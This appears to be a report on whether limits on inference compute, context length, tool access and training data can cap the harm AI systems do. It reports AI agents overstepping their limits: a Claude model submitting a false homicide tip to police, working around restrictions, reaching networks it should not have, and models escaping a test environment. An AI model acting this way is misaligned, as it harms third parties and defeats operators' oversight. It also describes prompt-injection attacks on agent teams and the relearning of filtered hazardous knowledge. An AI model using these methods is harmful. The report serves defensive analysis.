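The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how much models gain from more inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with unusually large inference budgets. In the main experiment, on five of the benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per run. The researchers ran each task five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without it. On most benchmarks, they counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct.

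| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
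| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages combine models with very different results, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 points when they were not, which shows that this feedback helps. On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times as large barely changed scores.

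The clearest evidence of continued gains came from "capture the flag" hacking exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. All ten models that McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10.

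AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gain from extra inference compute in human working time. Leading models are estimated to succeed 80 percent of the time on hacking tasks that would take a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. AISI also finds that longer tasks need more tokens: thousands for a job that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns against confusing this with using more compute on the same task. Both increase token use, but a token cap is better at stopping models from completing long tasks than short ones.

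The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a computer network, provides the nearest thing to a hard limit in these measurements. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. None of the models that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a cap of 20 million would have prevented all of them from finishing.

Such a cap applies only to the models used to estimate it. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better on AISI's shorter hacking tasks than the earlier trend predicted. AISI reports that, with only 2.5 million tokens, they succeeded nearly every time on the longest of these tasks, which take a person up to 12 hours. An operator who had relied on the 2-hour figure for that budget would have underestimated the length of task these models could complete by a factor of about six.

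Larger runs show how much work an agent can do without help. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, models have to recreate a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. Another run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training, though Epoch AI found signs that memorization did not dominate the results. A large budget did not guarantee success. When The Decoder covered the benchmark, the best score was 56 percent and every model failed on the most complex programs.

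Many agents can also work at once. If a company runs 10,000 agents on one problem for 90 hours, the total is 900,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent. A limit of 100 hours per agent would permit the entire run, so an operator has to limit the total across all agents.

### Proposals for counting inference

Legal thresholds for AI models generally apply to training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that they impose no duties on inference, and rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control it. Fifteen of them could use technology that major providers already have in production. One proposal in this literature would require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who buy computing power, as banks check theirs. This is harder for inference than for training, because a provider handles many small automated requests instead of a few large contracts.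 Ansari concludes that none of the 20 would be adequate against a powerful state that runs the models itself. Controls at the big providers are also less effective for models that people run on their own hardware.

Other proposals concern how testers report results. McFadyen and colleagues want testers to publish a curve of performance against inference compute instead of a single score, and to compare models at equal amounts of compute. METR describes the expenditure horizon, the highest spending at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. If an agent wins at every budget up to $5,000 and people win above that, its expenditure horizon is $5,000. The measure has no finite value once agents win at every budget.

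A regulator would learn much more from these curves than from one score, but a limit set in dollars would quickly become outdated. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. Other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. At a factor of 73, the $10,000 success in the earlier example would cost about $140 after one year.

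### What a context window limits

A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a short window restricts a model's memory but not the number of steps it can take. If the window grows in proportion to some function *s*(*n*) of the input length *n*, transformers of fixed size can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to *s*(*n*).

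The proof treats the context window as a queue. At each step the oldest token drops out at the front and the model writes a new one at the back, so the model can change the contents as they circulate. This lets a small memory support an extremely long calculation. For example, a counter with 100 binary digits needs 100 cells, but it takes about 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps to run through all its values.

Li and Wang let the window grow with the input, whereas a model in actual use has a fixed window. Cui and colleagues therefore argue that a system's power depends heavily on its context manager, the software that decides what goes into the window when the text no longer fits. They compare several kinds:

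- If the software replaces old text with a summary, the system has a fixed amount of memory, however long the input.
- If the software keeps the whole text outside, feeds it through the window piece by piece and adds each new token at the end, the memory grows in proportion to the input. A window of two tokens is enough for this.
- If the model can read and write an external memory, the system is Turing-complete.

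The fixed memory in the first case is an upper limit. For example, no such system can check whether two strings of any length are identical. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window of 130,000 tokens can have about 10^611,000 different contents, so the limit excludes hardly anything that an operator would worry about.

In practice, models can fail well before they fill the memory they have in theory. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, trained small transformers to solve Sudoku by a standard search, which tries a number and goes back when it gets stuck. Models that kept the whole search in the context window failed beyond a certain context length. Larger models handled longer contexts, but raising the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference.

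Models of the same size that regularly summarized their progress solved very hard puzzles reliably. This shows that a failure caused by a long context may disappear when the system stores its progress more compactly. The experiment used small models and one kind of puzzle, so it cannot show where a commercial model begins to fail.

### How work continues past the window

In McFadyen and colleagues' long runs, whenever the text in the context window passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written. This let runs continue to between 5 million and 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. These totals include input as well as output, so they overstate the amount of new text, but the runs still went far beyond what one window could hold.

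A summary may lose an exact detail, such as an account number. An agent can avoid this by writing notes to a file and opening the file when it needs them. With retrieval, software searches a large collection of documents and puts only the relevant passages into the context window. Recursive language models, proposed in 2025, keep the long text outside the window. The model writes code to search the text, divide it up and call further copies of a model on the pieces.

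Suppose a company wants an agent to go through 10,000 emails of 500 tokens each. That makes 5 million tokens, 25 times as much as a 200,000-token context window can hold. The agent could start 50 sub-agents, each of which reads 100,000 tokens and returns a 1,000-token report. The reports total 50,000 tokens, which fit easily in the main agent's window. The main agent may still miss a connection between two emails that went to different sub-agents, so a short window can make the work worse without preventing it.

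Reducing context length or compute can also increase harm, much as losing heat can cause frostbite. An agent with a short context window may have to rely on a summary of earlier text. If the summary leaves out the instruction never to pay an invoice above $10,000 without approval, the agent carries on without that rule. With a tight compute limit, an agent can run out of tokens halfway through moving a database, which may leave the database unusable.

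### Compute and context length against the five conditions

| Condition | Inference compute | Context length |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Fails for most harms. It holds for tasks such as a brute-force search for a key. | Fails, because a harmful command can be a few tokens long. |
| Closure | Holds for a sealed computer, but not if the system can use other machines. | Fails if software or a user can save text and bring it back. |
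| Complete inventory | Must include sub-agents, programs and the results of earlier computation. | Must include files, databases and the windows of other agents. |
| Measurability | Holds on the operator's own machines, but not for copies elsewhere. | Holds, because the developer sets the length of the window. |
| Known ceiling | Fails, because newer models do more with the same budget and one success has no fixed maximum of harm. | Fails, because nobody knows the most harm that a given number of tokens can do. |

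The results of earlier computation are the easiest item to overlook. Ruiloba Portilla summarizes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord that developers could use large amounts of inference to produce high-quality training data, then train a better model of about the same size on it. The new model might need only a hundred tokens for an answer that took the old one millions. Ruiloba Portilla finds that falling costs make this practical but cannot tell from public data whether developers do it. A user can get much the same effect by saving the answer from one long run and pasting it into a new conversation.

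A token budget limits how much text a system can write, and in a narrow setting this can also put an upper limit on harm. With a million output tokens, an agent can write at most 10,000 messages of 100 tokens. If each message reaches one person, and a bank caps each person's loss at $100, the total loss cannot exceed $1 million. But if the agent can use a mailing program, it can send a single 100-token message to a million people, and the possible loss rises to $100 million.

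## Tool access as a limit

An agent can act only through the programs, accounts and machines it can operate, so a list of its permissions is the closest thing an AI system has to an inventory of hazardous material. An operator can make this list before anything goes wrong, without predicting what the model will do. But permissions have no unit of measure comparable to grams or joules, and a single permission may give access to many others.

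### Least privilege and capability-based security

In most operating systems, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a downloaded calculator can delete that person's photographs, although it has no need to. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles for avoiding this. Under least privilege, each program and user has only the permissions that the job requires. Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object.

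Capability-based security applies both principles strictly. A program starts with no permissions and can affect only the objects to which it holds a reference, called a capability. Each capability identifies an object and its permitted uses, such as reading a file but not changing it, and the program cannot forge one. This meaning of "capability" is unrelated to how much a model can do.

An agent that runs under these rules may request any tool, but the request has no effect unless the agent holds the right reference. This holds however the model arrived at the request, as long as the software enforcing the rules works. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, ran agents on seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) of about 10,000 lines of code. Machine-checked proofs show that a program on seL4 can change only what its references let it change and learn only what they let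 it read. The proofs assume correct hardware and cover only certain configurations, which do not include Alhindi's prototype. Most agents rely on far larger, unverified software. Alhindi notes that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment because of a flaw in the software around it.

### Tracing what an agent can reach

A list of references shows only what an agent can affect directly. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the difference between permission and authority. Roughly, permission is direct access, while authority also includes effects through other programs. A program that cannot open a file but can get another program to rewrite it has authority over the file without having permission.

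Reachability analysis finds everything over which an agent has authority:

1. List the tools that the agent can use.
2. List everything that each tool can change, including messages that people or programs will read.
3. List everything that those things can change in turn.
4. Repeat step 3 until nothing new appears.

If *S*₀ is the set of tools and *C*(*S*) is the set of everything that the members of *S* can change, each round calculates

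*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ *C*(*S*ₖ)

and the analyst stops when *S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ. With *n* items in total, this takes at most *n* rounds, because every round except the last adds at least one item. The final set covers chains of events that nobody has imagined, as long as the list for each item is complete.

The procedure assumes that everything between the agent and the harm will do the worst it can. An analyst can get a smaller set by relying on how a program behaves. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, criticize earlier analyses for leaving this out. Researchers had considered only which programs hold which references, and so had "proven" that capability-based systems could not enforce some basic policies, such as withdrawing a permission. But relying on a program's behavior means counting it as a barrier, so the analyst has to show that the program will behave as expected.

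### A database, a $500 card and an email account

Suppose an office agent has read-only access to a customer database, a payment card capped at $500 and an email account. The card lets it spend up to $500 of the company's money, and the email account lets it add messages to the inbox of anyone with an email address. The database adds nothing to the set of things the agent can change, because the agent can only read it.

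The card limits direct spending to $500 only if the bank applies the cap to the total. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on a single action from limits on the sum of all actions. A cap of $500 per purchase would allow forty purchases totaling $20,000, and a cap of $500 per month would allow $6,000 in a year. Even a cap on the total would limit only the money lost, not what it buys, such as repeated attempts at a break-in.

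Email has no such limit, because the people who receive it act with their own powers. A clerk who believes a false invoice might pay $50,000 from the company's account, and a system administrator might reset a password. Both can also write to other people, so the analysis grows to include nearly everyone who uses email and everything they can affect. Like the 680-megaton limit for Castle Bravo, this result is too large to be useful.

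The email account also makes database access more dangerous, since the agent can copy customer records into a message. Read-only access stops the agent from changing the records but not from disclosing them.

To get a useful limit, the operator has to restrict the email. Suppose that the mail server delivers the agent's messages only to one clerk, and that the bank lets the clerk pay out at most $2,000 in total without a colleague's approval. The most money the company could lose would then be $2,500, but only if the clerk does not forward the message or persuade the colleague to approve more, so the analyst is now relying on two people as barriers.

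The analysis therefore has to include every person and system that could act on the agent's outputs. This applies even to a chatbot with no tools, because its user may act on its answers.

### A team of agents that pays suppliers

The same analysis can find risks in a group of agents that are not visible in any single agent. Alhindi built a team of five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One reads supplier email, one checks invoices, one approves payments and one makes them, while a coordinator assigns the work. No agent can make a payment alone, because the bank program requires both an approval and a payment order.

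The main danger to such a team is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a rule of thumb, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, can see private data, and can change something or send something out. All five agents follow this rule individually.

Alhindi's program uses the references each agent holds to trace where text can travel between agents. It finds every agent that untrusted text can reach and every agent that private data can reach, then flags any agent that is in both groups and can take action. It flagged four of the five agents in the payment team. Text from an email can pass from one agent to the next, or through a shared record of who did what, until it reaches an agent that can make payments.

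To test the prediction, Alhindi put a malicious email in the mailbox and ran the team 40 times. The email's hidden instruction reached the coordinator in 23 runs, and in seven of them the coordinator changed a supplier's bank account details. The attacker received no money because the invoices had been approved with the old details, but the next payment would have gone to the wrong account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the instruction reached any agent. The new design depends on that program working correctly, but a short program with four outputs is much easier to check than a language model.

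Alhindi also ran banking and messaging tasks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, using GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded 48 percent of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7 percent of the time when it could call only the functions each task required. Without an attack, the agent completed 68 percent of tasks with every function and 58 percent with the restricted set. That difference was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

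The 7 percent figure depends on how often this particular model obeyed the attacker, so a different experiment is more relevant to a worst-case bound. Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack needed, and 67 of 249 attacks (27 percent) succeeded. All 67 used only functions that the user's own task required. For example, an agent that needs to pay a bill must be able to send money, and that permission does not restrict who receives the money. The real figure could be higher, because Alhindi already knew each task's solution when choosing the permissions.

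### Separating instructions from data

Stopping the remaining attacks requires a check on how an agent uses each permission. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds one. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short computer program. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts the information the plan needs. The software that runs the plan tags each piece of information with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a security policy and allows or blocks the call.

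Suppose a user asks an AI system to message Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a group chat. The plan is to read the chat, extract the address and send the message. A malicious post in the chat cannot add another step, because the planning model doesn't receive the post. It may still cause the second model, which extracts the address, to return the wrong one. A policy against using addresses from untrusted sources would block that message, but it would also block one to the right address.

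*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee as a requirement that the agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which branch the agent takes, but cannot add a branch. A plan with many branches therefore leaves more room for harm. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks, and a deceptive web page could steer the agent into the wrong branch.

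CaMeL's guarantee covers attacks from outside. If the planning model misunderstands the request or writes a harmful plan for some other reason, CaMeL still treats the plan as trusted. Only the policies and permissions then limit the damage, so a worst-case bound that covers the model's own failures has to be based on them.

Protecting each agent does not protect a whole team either. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL. Untrusted text that one agent had handled correctly became part of its instruction to another, which then sent private data to an outsider. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a source of untrusted data. To remedy it, they pass instructions and data between agents separately. In tests on five models, an average of 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL,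 0.2 percent when each agent used it, and none with the remedy.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Du and colleagues measured much larger losses:

| Benchmark | Tasks done without a defense | Tasks done with CaMeL | Successful attacks without a defense | Successful attacks with CaMeL |
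|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 86.0% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| AgentDyn | 68.3% | 0% | 53.7% | 0.2% |
| ASB | 77.8% | 44.8% | 46.8% | 19.0% |
| DTap | 80.7% | 68.7% | 38.7% | 28.4% |

AgentDyn's open-ended tasks require the agent to adapt its plan to what it finds, which is hard when the plan is written in advance. On DTap, CaMeL reduced task completion less but also stopped far fewer attacks. Some of the attacks that succeeded may have changed the data in a planned step instead of adding a new step, which CaMeL's guarantee does not rule out.

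Du and colleagues were promoting a rival system, so they had an interest in the result. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, also found that CaMeL reduced the success rate on a benchmark of industrial tasks, by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Foerster and colleagues' version for computer screens kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

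Later designs try to reduce the overhead or add further checks. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so an agent does not work for hours on a plan whose last step breaks a rule. Before the agent reads any tool's output, *CapLite* (2026), a design for small models, locks in every action that changes something.

RATION, the rival system, lets the agent adapt its plan but tracks totals such as money spent and emails sent. It completed 83.6 percent of AgentDojo tasks and stopped nearly every attack. RATION strictly enforces limits that the user states. It also sets thresholds for tool calls and tokens based on past runs, but each time the agent exceeds a threshold, RATION issues a warning and raises that threshold by half. After five warnings, the threshold is 7.6 times its original value. These thresholds can therefore reveal unusual behavior, but they do not set an upper limit.

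### Unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a false tip that it might have seen someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive,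 but "did not rule out form submissions".

The police found out from Anthropic on October 7 and called the delay unacceptable. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police records showed that the tip had been marked as spam and never forwarded. A spam filter at the receiving end, not the limits on the agent, prevented any harm to the investigation.

The instructions listed prohibited actions, so they permitted anything their writers had not thought of. Least privilege allows only the access a task needs. If the agent had been able to open only a fixed set of practice pages, it could not have reached the police site, even if nobody had considered the possibility of a false tip. Written instructions also work only if the model follows them. Anthropic said that in most of the reported cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping when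 it could not complete a task. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behavior.

### When the limit is strong and when it is nominal

Tool access comes closer than compute or context length to meeting the necessity condition. A model cannot cause harm through its outputs if no person or machine acts on them. The exception is harm from inaction, as with the patient monitor that fails to raise an alarm. Removing its access to the alarm would make the harm more likely.

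Closure depends on whether the agent can gain new permissions. In Alhindi's team, the references are fixed before the system starts. An agent that can open accounts, install programs or ask an administrator for access may gain permissions that were not on the original list, much as a fusion reactor can make tritium that it did not start with.

The inventory can also be wrong from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet connection but had one because of a configuration mistake. An inventory based on the test descriptions would have omitted the internet.

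An operator can in principle measure an agent's permissions by reading them before it runs, but they are often scattered among passwords, network rules and program code. On seL4, one specification contains all the references, but the specification for the five-agent payment team ran to 60,207 lines, so only a program could check it.

Some tools, such as a payment card capped at $500, have a known limit on the harm an AI system can do with them, but others, such as an email account, do not. Counting the tools doesn't measure the hazard, because a system with ten calculators can do less harm than one with a single bank account. The analyst needs a separate limit for each tool, just as each toxic chemical needs its own.

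These conditions are easiest to meet when the agent has no network connection, can operate only a few things and takes only actions that people can reverse. For example, an agent might sort photographs on an offline computer that is backed up every night to a disk, which is then unplugged. If the agent deletes everything, the owner loses at most one day's changes and the time it takes to restore the rest. If the disk stays connected, the agent can erase the backup too. The limit also depends on the computer staying offline, because a backup cannot reverse the disclosure of a private photograph.

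Tool access places no real limit on an agent that has an open web browser, unrestricted email or permission to run any program on a networked computer. AISI deliberately enabled internet access when it tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. An operator could describe such access in one line, but a reachability analysis would have to include every website that accepts input and everyone who acts on that input.

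## Training data as a limit

Permissions limit what an AI system can act on, but not the information it can give a user who has tools of their own. A developer might limit that information by controlling the training data. Removing every document on a dangerous subject before training would follow Haddon's first strategy, which is to avoid creating the hazard. The idea appeals most to developers of open-weight models, because anyone can download such a model and train it to stop refusing requests. Training it to stop refusing would not supply the facts that were removed.

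Pretraining is the main stage of training, on a huge general collection of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Data filtering removes selected material from the training data before pretraining starts.

### Removing hazardous text before training

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the data and the others on data filtered to remove certain biology texts that could help someone cause harm. To build the filters, they compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Their strongest filter removed every document with two or more of these terms, or 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. For the last 50 billion tokens, they also tried a milder filter, which ran such documents through a classifier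 (a small model that sorts text into categories) and removed only those classified as hazardous. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

On a standard multiple-choice test of the subject, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately. The models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on the harder version, and the researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

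The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens about the missing subject. This took 10,000 steps, or about 17 hours on two powerful chips. The filtering still substantially limited how much the models relearned. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that someone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing power. The research collection they used and its tests had cost more than $200,000 to produce. They also point out that such an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attack may exist. An engineer trying to bound the worst case needs an upper bound.

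Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's study. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents that a classifier had flagged as useful for making weapons of mass destruction. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, against 25 percent for guessing. The margin over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8, with no significant loss on other tests. But the unfiltered model was not far above chance, so the result is weak evidence of how much filtering would reduce a strong model's hazardous knowledge. The study did not test fine-tuning.

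Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When they removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. The figure was about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents instead. The effect of both methods grew with model size. However, larger filtered models also needed less fine-tuning data, relative to their original training data, to catch up with an unfiltered model.

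### A genome model without certain viruses

Evo 2, an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences in the way a language model predicts text, is described by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They trained the largest version on 9.3 trillion tokens of DNA from all domains of life. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, so that the public model would not help anyone design a human virus. In their own tests, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of such viruses poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured effects of mutations on human viral proteins.

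Two other groups later tested whether the exclusion would hold. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a smaller version of Evo 2 on some of the excluded material. The model soon predicted close relatives of that material well, and at low cost, but it improved much less on distant relatives, and in one case hardly at all. They also found that the model's internal calculations already held information useful for some of the predictions before fine-tuning. Brixi and colleagues had tested only the model's output, so their checks could not have revealed this.

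For the second test, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on a small set of excluded sequences (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). On a prediction task about a virus outside that set, the model's performance rose from chance to slightly above it, still well below that of a specialized tool. Both groups measured prediction and did not test whether the model could design anything that works. Black and colleagues add that average accuracy may be the wrong measure, because someone who wants to cause harm can tolerate many failures.

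### Inferring what was left out

A filter can remove a statement but leave others that imply it. Suppose a developer deletes every sentence that gives the location of Paris. The remaining text still includes its distances from London (344 km), Berlin (878 km) and Madrid (1,053 km). Each distance puts the city somewhere on a circle, and the three circles meet at only one point.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can make this kind of inference. After fine-tuning on distances between an unnamed city and known ones, a model could identify the city as Paris and use that fact to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. Models that had seen only the results of single coin tosses could tell whether the coin was biased, and models that had seen only pairs of *x* and *f*(*x*) could state *f* and calculate its inverse. These experiments showed that such inference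 is possible, but the researchers had gathered the hints into a fine-tuning set. In pretraining data, hints about a dangerous subject would be scattered among trillions of other tokens.

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) removed a skill from the entire training set. They trained models to predict moves using only chess games that contained no check, meaning that neither king ever came under attack. They then showed the models the first check in games that did contain one. The models ranked the human player's reply first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models with ordinary training.

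A model could do fairly well at this by preferring generally good moves, so Marosi and Antal also tested pairs of positions with the same two candidate moves. Each move answers the check in one position and is illegal in the other, so a model that ignored the board could never get both right. Models with ordinary training got both right in at least 93 percent of pairs, and the largest model trained on data without checks did so in 78 percent. It had inferred much of the rule from how the pieces move in other positions.

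In a related experiment, a chess model's input included games with checks, but the model was not trained on the replies to them. It only partly inferred how to respond. When its king was in check, it still gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the attack.

In another case, Marosi and Antal found that a model inferred hardly any of what its training had skipped. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in which a matching digit shows where a ring of atoms closes. A model whose training had skipped the closing digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. The digits are a convention of the notation, whereas the replies to a check follow from other rules of chess. Filtering should therefore work better on arbitrary facts than on facts that follow from what the model still learns.

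### Supplying the missing material later

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use the biology missing from their training data when it was supplied in the prompt, though they could not recall it. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, write 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without the summary of a particular scientific paper but easy with it. The filtered and unfiltered models all did well with that summary in the prompt. An agent with a search tool can find such a text and put it in the context window itself.

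Circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text, did stop the models from using the summaries. But none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined further fine-tuning with text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone with a search tool could read the material, so the model may add little. That is reassuring for a 6.9-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions, but less so for a model that can apply what it reads to a long task.

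Further training can restore the knowledge permanently. When Marosi and Antal put the missing replies back into the training of their most advanced chess models, the models reached a set level of skill with less than 1 percent of the tokens that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5 percent including some preparatory steps. As a control, they taught the same models a scrambled rule that was just as hard for a new model to learn, which took 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens as the real rule. The saving therefore came largely from related knowledge the models already had.

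The researchers found the same pattern in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They removed 97 percent of the text about Rust, a programming language, from its training data and then asked it to write short Rust programs. Of its attempts, 18 percent compiled (passed the basic check a computer makes before running a program), compared with 45 percent for an unfiltered model. The researchers then trained both models further on unfiltered text, using 13 percent as many tokens as in the original training. After this, the filtered model's programs compiled 37 percent of the time and the unfiltered model's 41 percent.

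Filtering increases the amount of training needed to gain a capability, and O'Brien and colleagues showed that it took more than the 305 million tokens they used. Those tokens amounted to only 0.055 percent of their models' pretraining, so the two studies do not contradict each other. The amount needed also falls as models improve. In chess and ordinary text, Marosi and Antal found that the number of tokens needed fell about tenfold each time a normally trained model's odds of success at the same stage rose by a factor of 2.7.

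### How much a model can memorize

A model with a fixed number of parameters can store only a limited amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small transformers on random tokens. Random data contains no patterns, so a model can predict it only by memorizing it. Each sequence had 64 tokens, chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Identifying one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains

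64 × 11 = 704 bits.

The researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the whole dataset with the model's help, and subtracted this from the number needed without it to measure how much the model had memorized. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount grew and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Across the models, the maximum averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter.

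At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could memorize

8,000,000,000 × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes.

If a model that can store about 29 billion bits were trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would have room for only about one bit per 520 tokens, so it could not keep a full copy of its training data.

Morris and colleagues describe their 3.6 figure as a lower bound rather than an upper limit, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. The result also depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with a different family of transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

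The size of the file that holds a model's parameters strictly limits how much information the model can contain. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold at most 128 billion bits. It therefore cannot contain more than a billion random 128-bit encryption keys, however its developer trained it. This gives a valid upper limit on how much secret data someone could steal through a model, much as a connection's capacity limits how much data it can carry.

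A limit of 28.8 billion bits is of little use against hazardous knowledge, because a dangerous set of instructions might need only a few pages. Good compression reduces English text to about one bit per letter, so 28.8 billion bits would hold more than 50,000 books.

A limit on stored facts also does not limit what a model can work out from them. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add. A table of all the sums would be far too large for any model to store, but the method children learn at school fits in a few lines. Someone who knows the method can work out any sum in the table without having seen it.

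Morris and colleagues saw a similar change when they trained models on real text. Once the dataset was too large to memorize, the models retained less about individual passages and became better at predicting new ones. With enough data, the models could complete training passages no more often than unseen ones. A model can therefore produce a correct passage that was not in its data, and a shortage of storage may push it toward learning general rules.

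### What filtering achieves

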